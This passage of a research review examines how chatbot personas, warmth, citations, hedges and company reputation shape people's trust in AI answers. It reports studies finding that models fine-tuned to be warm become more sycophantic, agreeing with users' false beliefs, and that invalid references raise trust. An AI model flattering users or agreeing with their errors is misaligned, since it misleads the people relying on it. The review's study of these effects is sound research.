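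The style made no detectable difference to how competent, well-meaning or trustworthy people found the assistant. Competence scores were almost identical, at 11.39 out of 15 for the scientific version and 11.45 for the friendly one. It also didn't detectably change how often people agreed with the assistant, or how many of three true-or-false questions they answered correctly. But with fewer than 30 people per version, the study would usually miss any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

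The facts were meant to match, but the researchers added statistics to the scientific version after an early draft didn't seem scientific. Because evidence counts as content, this changed the content slightly as well as the persona. The true-or-false questions were also an imperfect measure of reliance. One participant believed the chatbot's false claim that the danger starts above 600 mg of caffeine, reasoned that 500 mg was close to that, and so answered correctly.

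Two-thirds of participants opened no links. Participants who read the friendly version loaded the source pages more often, but the pattern seemed to depend on health literacy, which is how well people can find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy checked more after friendly answers, while people with low health literacy checked more after scientific ones. Degachi and colleagues suggest that scientific language may have reassured the more literate readers and confused the less literate ones, who then looked for help. But only 17 people had low health literacy, and four participants accounted for at least 40% of all page loads, so the finding needs repeating with a much larger group.

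### Human likeness

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) first surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries about what made a chatbot seem human or not. They mostly mentioned how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, morality or consciousness.

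The researchers then varied such features for 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and chatted with it in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. Every version of the chatbot used GPT-4o. The most human version had a local first name and a human emoji, varied its reply speed, wrote informally, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human version had a robot emoji and kept to facts in a neutral tone. Two more versions had only the human presentation or only the sociable manner. Because people talked freely, the answers differed between versions.

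In the questionnaire, participants reported how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information to be correct and whether they would trust it more than other people. They also played a trust game, which economists use to measure trust by what people do with money. Each player started with 100 points, convertible to cash, and decided how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to give back.

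Someone who sent 60 points kept 40, and the AI received 180. She finished with 130 points if the AI returned half and 40 if it returned nothing. Sending points left her better off only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received.

People found the most human version more human than the least human one, by 0.39 on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages (d = 0.25). But they sent both versions almost the same number of points (d = 0.002), and equivalence tests ruled out differences larger than d = 0.20. Trust ratings did not rise overall either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this is because the human touches did not change how competent or intelligent people found the chatbot.

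The game is better evidence of whether participants expected the AI to be generous than of whether they believed what it said. They had read that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so they were relying on its goodwill. A patient could expect a chatbot to keep every point and still believe what it says about ibuprofen. The question about correct information is closer to measuring trust in an answer, but participants didn't have to act on anything the chatbot had said about food.

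The overall result may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised people's stated trust and their wish to use the AI again. In Japan, the version with human presentation but no sociable manner lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users expect more of human-like machines because they know them well, and that they find an imperfect imitation insincere.

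The Japanese participants did not find the most human version significantly more human, which weakens that explanation. They may have disliked something more specific, such as slower replies or informal language from a stranger. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers compared three versions with the least human one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons, and about five of those would look significant even if the design had no effect. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory.

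Human-like behaviour can also put people off. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used an AI model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by affirming the user's feelings, claiming emotions of its own or speaking as if the two had a personal bond. Readers liked these chatbots less than ones without such behaviour and had less cognitive trust in them, meaning trust based on judging a source capable and dependable. This was found in a US sample of 628 people and a later sample of 3,646 people in four countries. The effect was stronger among women and older people.

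These readers were judging someone else's conversation, and affection that looks false or excessive to an onlooker may feel different to a lonely person who receives it. The wording also changed, and the experiments didn't measure reliance, so they don't contradict the trust game's null result. But they make it harder to assume that a chatbot gains trust by acting like a friend.

### Warmth and personalisation

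In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 UK adults to judge a plan to protect an invented city from floods. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts. Afterwards, they made their decision and rated their confidence again.

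The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm. In the warm version, it used emojis and praised the participant's questions. The assistant also explained its points either in general terms or through analogies to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The analogies made answers about 21 words longer but added no arguments.

The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made it about 7 points less persuasive, and so did tailoring alone. An assistant with both was only 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that praise and emojis made the assistant look less competent or too eager to persuade, and that the analogies diluted its arguments. References to a person's hobbies may also seem odd from an otherwise impersonal assistant, which would explain why they didn't make the warm assistant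 even less persuasive.

These differences did not carry over to decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. No group decided twice without the assistant, so we can't tell exactly how much of the switching the assistant caused, but the imbalance suggests that it caused most.

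Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed participants' trust. The questionnaire measured competence trust, the belief that the assistant can do its job, and emotional trust, which is closer to feeling comfortable relying on it. People with more competence trust were more likely to follow the assistant over the experts, but emotional trust did not predict their decisions. A persona that makes people comfortable may therefore have little effect on reliance unless it also makes the assistant seem competent.

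The evidence for this is modest. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have called the assistant competent because they had just followed it. The two kinds of trust were also closely correlated (about 0.77), which makes their effects hard to separate. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had less competence trust but followed the assistant more, so competence trust can't be the whole explanation.

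Earlier results on personalisation conflict. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details, persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did, and a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation made no difference. It also reports that Lin and colleagues found personalisation to be the most effective strategy in their first three experiments, where every chatbot personalised its answers. When a fourth experiment added a chatbot that did not, the advantage was no longer significant.

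### Likeable personas and wrong answers

The flood budget had no right answer, so it can't show whether warmth makes people accept mistakes. The same team tested this in another experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer beside each. Every participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones. For example, when asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil, the chatbot answered either Colombia, which is correct, or Venezuela.

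Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. The warm chatbot restyled the neutral chatbot's answers, adding "Amazing question!" at the start and emojis throughout, so the claims stayed the same. People could check the answers anywhere online, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The odds that a person agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm as when it was neutral (p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a mistake from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The margin of error on the 67% runs from 52% to 80%, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

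The researchers stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the odds of agreeing with correct answers rose almost as much, by a factor of 1.9, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The two estimates are much too close to show that warmth works differently on mistakes. They look like the flat bonus in the invented brand example, which raises acceptance regardless of the answer's quality. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the effect was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

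Warmth also did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's mistake might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The warm chatbot's users were no less likely to check its answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none.

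People who trusted chatbots more in general checked other sources less and accepted more answers, right and wrong. The researchers treated this trust as a lasting trait, but they measured it after the task, when the chatbot's manner could already have changed it. If warmth did raise trust, holding trust constant in the analysis would hide part of warmth's effect.

The table lists the persona experiments by whether they could show people accepting a mistake.

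| Experiment | Persona change | Wrong answers | Effect on accepting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Warm or neutral | Half | Odds of agreement about doubled, with no clear fall in accuracy |
| Degachi and colleagues | Friendly or scientific | One in three | None detected among 57 people |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warmth and tailoring | No right answer | Not tested |
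| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human likeness | None planned | Not tested |
| Langevin and colleagues | Doctor or survivor | None | Not tested |
| Anthis and colleagues | Companion behaviour | None planned | Not tested |

The claim that a likeable persona makes people accept wrong answers therefore rests largely on one result with a wide margin of error. *The Decision to Verify* cites some support from Takayanagi and colleagues, whose participants trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. The experiments may also understate the effect of warmth, because their neutral chatbots were already fairly friendly. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 on a seven-point scale in the experiment with factual questions and 4.49 in the flood experiment. A cold assistant would make a stronger comparison.

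### Training a model to be warm

In the scripted experiments, researchers kept the facts the same in the friendly and plain answers. A company that makes its assistant friendlier can't be sure the facts will stay the same, because it changes the model that writes the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how this change affects the answers.

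Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to preserve every fact while adding reassurance, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. They then fine-tuned five existing models, training them further on these replies, and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine.

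The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for any of the four tests.

The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It also grew when the user stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France. When a message contained both a mistaken belief and an emotional remark, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 6.8 points when it contained neither. A patient's message would contain both if she said she was worried and wrongly thought ibuprofen was safe with warfarin.

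Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the new replies. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their ability in mathematics and general knowledge, which suggests that the training changed how they answered people more than what they could do.

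Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They fine-tuned three models on about ten times as many conversations from the same collection, and added a version that kept ChatGPT's original replies. The table shows their results on three tests that both papers used, averaged over the three models.

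| Test | Change in accuracy after training on original replies | Change after training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on ordinary replies did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, even uniformly warm replies did little harm to general knowledge or mathematics.

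The two papers use different controls, and neither uses both. The cold models show that fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce accuracy, while the models trained on the original replies show that it can, even without added warmth. The results may differ because ChatGPT's old replies were worse than what the newer models would have written, and GPT-4o improved them when it made them cold and concise. Training the same models on original, cold and warm replies would test this.

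Shi and colleagues also had little chance of detecting the harm that worried Ibrahim and colleagues most. The original models resisted agreeing with the user only about 4% to 6% of the time in their test, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Their results also contain some evidence against uniform warmth, though it is mixed. After training on the matched examples, all three warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of honesty under pressure. Models trained to be warm only in emotional conversations, and firm or professional elsewhere, scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones. However, that test has just 125 questions, and in the larger experiment warm replies did better on it than the original ones.

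A company can also make an assistant warm without training, by adding instructions to the hidden text that guides it in every conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than training did. Shi and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model and the task. A warm instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. For Llama, a smaller model from Meta, it raised the score on mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved the score on medical reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

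If warmth both raises errors and makes readers more likely to accept them, the effects multiply. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users believe half of those, or 10. If warmth training raised the number of wrong answers to 27, users would believe about 14. If the warm manner also raised the share of wrong answers they believed from 50% to 67%, the middle estimate from the factual questions, they would believe about 18. That estimate is very uncertain, and neither paper on warmth training measured whether people believed the answers.

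## Experiments that change the quality and presentation of the answer

People can reject a chatbot's mistakes only if something reveals them, whatever the chatbot's name or manner. Some researchers have tested this by making the answer right or wrong. Others have kept the claims the same and added features that readers associate with quality, such as citations, careful wording or a longer explanation. Comparing the two kinds of experiment helps to show whether people notice quality or only the features they associate with it.

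### Right and wrong medical advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot conversations. The conversations covered chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five inaccurate. An AI system wrote them all, with instructions to vary the accuracy, the tone and whether the answer included a disclaimer.

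Inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, somewhat less than the drop for the chatbot that called the sky brown in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment. On average, 75% of participants thought a piece of accurate advice was accurate, and 23% thought the same of inaccurate advice. If believing an answer counts as accepting it, quality sensitivity was just over 50 percentage points. Trust had no clear relation to age, health literacy or experience with medical chatbots.

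People recognised some of the five errors much more often than others. The rest of the participants in each row were neutral.

| Inaccurate advice about | Wording | Thought it accurate | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 36% | 42% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 42% |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 58% |
| Child with a high fever | Confident | 17% | 71% |
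| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 77% |

The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous". Readers need no medical training to doubt the word "never". The headache answer gave eye strain or dehydration as the cause and suggested rest and water. That is plausible for most headaches, so to spot the mistake readers had to know that disturbed vision can be a sign of something serious.

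Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect when people know a condition can be dangerous, as with chest pain, than when it is ambiguous, as with heartburn, but their figures for those two conditions suggest the opposite. Detection may have depended more on how crude the error was than on the danger of the condition.

The two errors that people believed most often were the two with tentative wording. With only five errors, we can't tell whether the wording made them more believable or whether they were subtler. The conversations appeared in a fixed order, and Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check it. The margin of error on the 2.0-point effect is narrow (1.9 to 2.1), but it doesn't account for how much the result might vary with different errors.

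Tentative wording hardly changed how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded. For accurate advice, their ratings averaged 5.4 out of 7 with confident wording and 5.3 with tentative wording. For inaccurate advice, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. Participants seem to have judged the chatbot's confidence partly by whether they believed it, which is consistent with a halo effect. The tentative wording was also mild, and the researchers did not test whether people noticed it.

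### Mistakes that readers cannot see

The errors in that study came from an AI system told to write bad advice. Models also make mistakes when they are meant to answer correctly, and these are usually harder to spot. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied such mistakes in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of their 301 US participants saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct.

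When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how often the answers to the exam questions were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right one the higher probability about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but a more accurate model's remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to see.

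Medical answers can be just as hard to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people who did not know who had written an answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid, complete and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were about as willing to act on them. In a Pew Research Center survey, a third of US adults who get news from chatbots said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true, while 24% said they find it easy.

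Even experts miss errors in advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received wrong advice on two of the eight cases.

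Both groups of doctors diagnosed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. The stated source had no detectable effect on their diagnoses, although the margins of error are too wide to rule out an effect. But radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, so here too a label affected ratings more clearly than behaviour.

The radiologists also rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Yet 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others misdiagnosed both cases for which they had wrong advice. No group worked without advice, so some of these doctors might have missed the diagnoses anyway. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the problem was in a part of the image that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

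Lay readers are therefore most likely to catch a wrong answer when it contradicts common knowledge or itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who noticed inconsistencies in an explanation relied less on wrong answers. The wrong answer about warfarin contradicts neither, so the patient would have to know about the interaction already or check another source to find the mistake.

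### Citations that few people open

Citations make this kind of checking easier, but they can also make people who never use them trust an answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a Google search had found for the answer. For others, they were random links taken from earlier participants' questions, so they could be unrelated to the answer.

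Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none, but the one direct comparison they describe doesn't show this. Answers with random citations that participants had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference could be due to chance.

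The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so its margins of error are too narrow. The search for links ran after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the answer was not based on even the relevant links.

Participants checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations, which meant only holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On that view, people check because they already have doubts. An odd-looking web address might also create doubts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't assign anyone to check.

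Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested citations on a much larger scale at MIT, with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, for nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. They rated their trust on five seven-point items, including accuracy and completeness.

Adding references raised trust and willingness to share the answer, with no detectable difference between valid references and ones that were broken, irrelevant or invented. When the nine questions were analysed separately, the gain in trust was statistically significant for only three, on inflation, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI. The gain was larger among people without a college degree. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some closer reading.

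The invalid references did not make the answers wrong, because the text stayed the same. The experiment shows that people respond to the appearance of support, but not how many more false answers they accept because of it. The result may differ from Ding and colleagues' because the problem was harder to see. An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, while a link from someone else's question often looks out of place as soon as its address appears.

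Li and Aral also showed people an invented percentage of users who had found the answer helpful. People trusted the answer less when this figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. Such a figure is even easier to fake than a citation, and readers cannot check it.

Good sources can still help people judge an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. In this report's terms, the sources raised quality sensitivity, whereas invalid references can raise trust without raising quality sensitivity. The researchers chose sources with correct, high-quality information, so anyone who opened a source for a wrong answer could find the mistake.

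*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) says that participants in that study clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggests that some of the benefit may have come from the sources' reputations instead of their contents. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could read two evidence documents in the same window, with the names of the sources removed.

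Participants said the evidence was the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. People who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the evidence, while those who trusted it more tended to rely more on the AI's explanation. Ding and colleagues likewise found that checking was associated with lower trust. Many participants also tried to guess how reliable the unnamed sources were, so even people who read the evidence wanted to know who had produced it.

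*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (d = 0.44), but their reliance on it did not detectably change. A sample this small would miss a modest change.

### Trust borrowed from news publishers

If people seldom open a link, the name of the source may matter more than the content of the page. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body. Over 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source and around 10% when they completely distrusted it.

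The AOP has a commercial interest in this result. Publishers want AI companies to pay for their articles, and Reeves uses the figures to argue that AI companies can't do without them.

The survey also doesn't show that a trusted name caused the trust. People who trust the news may be more trusting in general, and they may not react the way they say they do. An experiment that randomly assigned a well-known or an unknown publisher's name to the same answer would address both problems. The published figures also don't include an answer without a source, and neither does the comparison of Oppenheimer with *Pravda*.

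The AOP's accounts of whether people click through from an AI answer are hard to reconcile. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), on the AOP's own website, describes a paradox in which people who trust the source more are more likely to accept an answer without clicking through. But Reeves reports that trust also makes people more likely to click, and that almost half of those who trust a source open at least one link. The share willing to stop at the AI's answer was 32% among people who completely trusted the source and 35% among those who completely distrusted it.

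An independent six-country study, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, found that only about a third of people who see AI search answers consistently click through to the sources. A publisher's name can therefore influence many readers who never see what the publisher wrote, which the AI may have misreported.

In that case, people could also come to distrust the publisher. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* describes BBC research that found distorted answers from leading AI assistants and linked them to declining trust in news. The BBC also has a stake in that finding, because these assistants use its journalism.

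### Hedges and confidence scores

An assistant can also help readers with mistakes they can't see by saying when it is unsure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may mean little.

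The wording of a hedge seems to matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty. People may take the first as a judgement about this answer and the second as a routine caution.

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had models explain the same answers in low-, medium- and high-confidence wording. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each increase in the confidence of the wording, for every model and type of question. Denecke and Gabarron found almost no effect of tone, perhaps because a "probably" in the middle of an answer is much easier to miss than "I am not sure" at the start.

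Hedges help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often on the wrong ones. Suppose readers accept 80% of confident answers and 30% of hedged ones. If the assistant hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, readers will accept 55% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones, a quality sensitivity of 20 points. If it hedges 30% of both, they will accept 65% of both, down from 80% without hedges, and their sensitivity will be zero.

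Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these ratings from existing data, so nobody used an assistant that hedged this way.

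Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people choose more correct answers. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Outside the laboratory, a patient who doubts the answer about warfarin can ring a pharmacist, but this experiment did not measure whether hedges prompt people to seek help.

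Villavicencio and colleagues let 192 participants open links and search the web while answering eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. Other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words where the model's confidence was lower.

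The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. The other two displays did not raise agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. With the diagram, people also searched and checked links less, so they seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

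The displays differed in appearance, level of detail and how the researchers calculated the scores, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. Villavicencio and colleagues also did not select answers by how good their uncertainty scores were, noting that current scoring methods often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. A display can't direct readers to a mistake that received a high confidence score.

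Even if confidence scores are accurate, so that 80% of the answers marked as 80% certain are right, readers still can't tell which ones are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research which found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't improve their decisions.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers were right or wrong, and most came with a confidence indicator, sources or both. Both had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

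The first of these measurements is closer to everyday use, because people usually have to act before they know whether an answer was right. The researchers worked with Meta, which makes its own chatbot, and several of them were Meta employees at the time.

Their interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason why confidence indicators have small effects. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

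Li and Aral found that colour-coding text by the model's certainty lowered trust and willingness to share. They write in their abstract that this happened whether the confidence shown was high or low. However, one version highlighted only the uncertain passages in orange, and the other added green for confident ones. No version used green alone, and trust fell less when green was added, so the orange passages could explain the whole loss. People also clicked less and spent less time on the results when they saw highlighting, so they seem to have discounted the answers without examining them more closely.

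### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is usually less informative than a hedge, because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven answers with a disclaimer. It was 88% for two of the answers without one. The content of the answer seems to have mattered more than whether it had a disclaimer. But the disclaimers varied in wording, and only one of the five inaccurate answers had one, so the study can't show whether disclaimers protect people from mistakes.

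Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied the position and boldness of disclaimers on short advisory texts and found no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimers had influenced them. This is weak evidence from a school student's exploratory study of 52 people. Respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the highest-rated version, so the question did not measure influence well.

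### Longer answers and explanations

Longer answers can raise people's confidence even when the answers admit doubt. Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment compared long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and bare statements of about nine words. People were more confident in the short explanations than in the bare statements, and most confident in the long ones. But the long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave the right answer the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

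The longer versions also gave more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the number of words or to the reasoning. An explanation can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong, because a model can usually produce plausible reasons for both right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* likewise found that explanations made people rely more on both. This resembles the flat bonus from an invented brand in the earlier example, but here the bonus comes from the answer's text.

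Li and Aral showed some participants Google's explanation of how AI Overviews works, which describes "high quality web results" as a way to reduce errors. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI and so had no experience of their own to compare it with.

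## Surveys and interviews on trust in AI companies

Pollsters ask people about real companies, whose names come with years of products, news and politics that an invented label lacks. The results show a company's reputation, how it differs between groups of people and how it changes. They can't show why anyone believed a particular answer, because pollsters don't present the same answer under different company names.

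### AI companies in general and by name

Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Another 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence.

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a July poll in closely contested congressional districts, where 23% viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a national poll from October, 46% viewed AI itself favourably and 45% unfavourably. The polls covered different populations three months apart, but the difference is large, and people seem to like the technology more than the companies.

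People trust named companies and products more than AI companies as a group. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, reports whether US adults trust each brand "to do the right thing". The table's last column leaves out people with no opinion.

| Brand (March and April 2026) | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
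| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |

Pollsters often report net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Anthropic and Meta AI both have a net score of 8, but most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic. Two-thirds have an opinion of Meta AI, and they are nearly evenly split between trust and distrust.

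Laughlin also ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories. The ranking counts only distrust among people who know each brand, so most of these brands could still have more supporters than critics. When the same firm asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, "AI companies" had a net score of −14. People may associate that phrase with layoffs and deepfakes, but think of "Gemini" as a tool on their phone.

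The wording of a question can change a trust score from positive to negative. In Laughlin's figures, ChatGPT has a net trust score of +11 in the UK. YouGov gives it −37 on Reputation, its measure of consumer trust, among British people who have heard of it. The same people gave ChatGPT +11 for general impression and +10 for whether they would recommend it. A poll figure for trust in a company therefore means little without the wording of the question, and few of these questions are about whether the company's answers are right.

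### The assistant and its maker

Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT and OpenAI separately, and some Americans evidently trust the product more than the company. ChatGPT's net trust score was 18 and OpenAI's was 9. Fewer people have an opinion of OpenAI, which pulls its score towards zero, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If everyone had an opinion of OpenAI and split in the same proportions as those who already do, its score would rise only to about 16.

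People in Navigator Research's focus groups also talked about AI companies and chatbots' answers separately. A woman in North Carolina without health insurance said she talks to ChatGPT about anything and had sent it pictures of her freckles. "AI will tell me if I should see a doctor or not," she said, and the alternative she mentioned was calling her mother. She said nothing about OpenAI or its motives. When people in other groups criticised Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, they talked about taxes and political influence, not about whether a chatbot's answers were true. Navigator Research chose these few quotations, so they can't show how common either attitude is, but they fit Sundar and Nass's finding that people using a computer don't ordinarily think about whoever made it.

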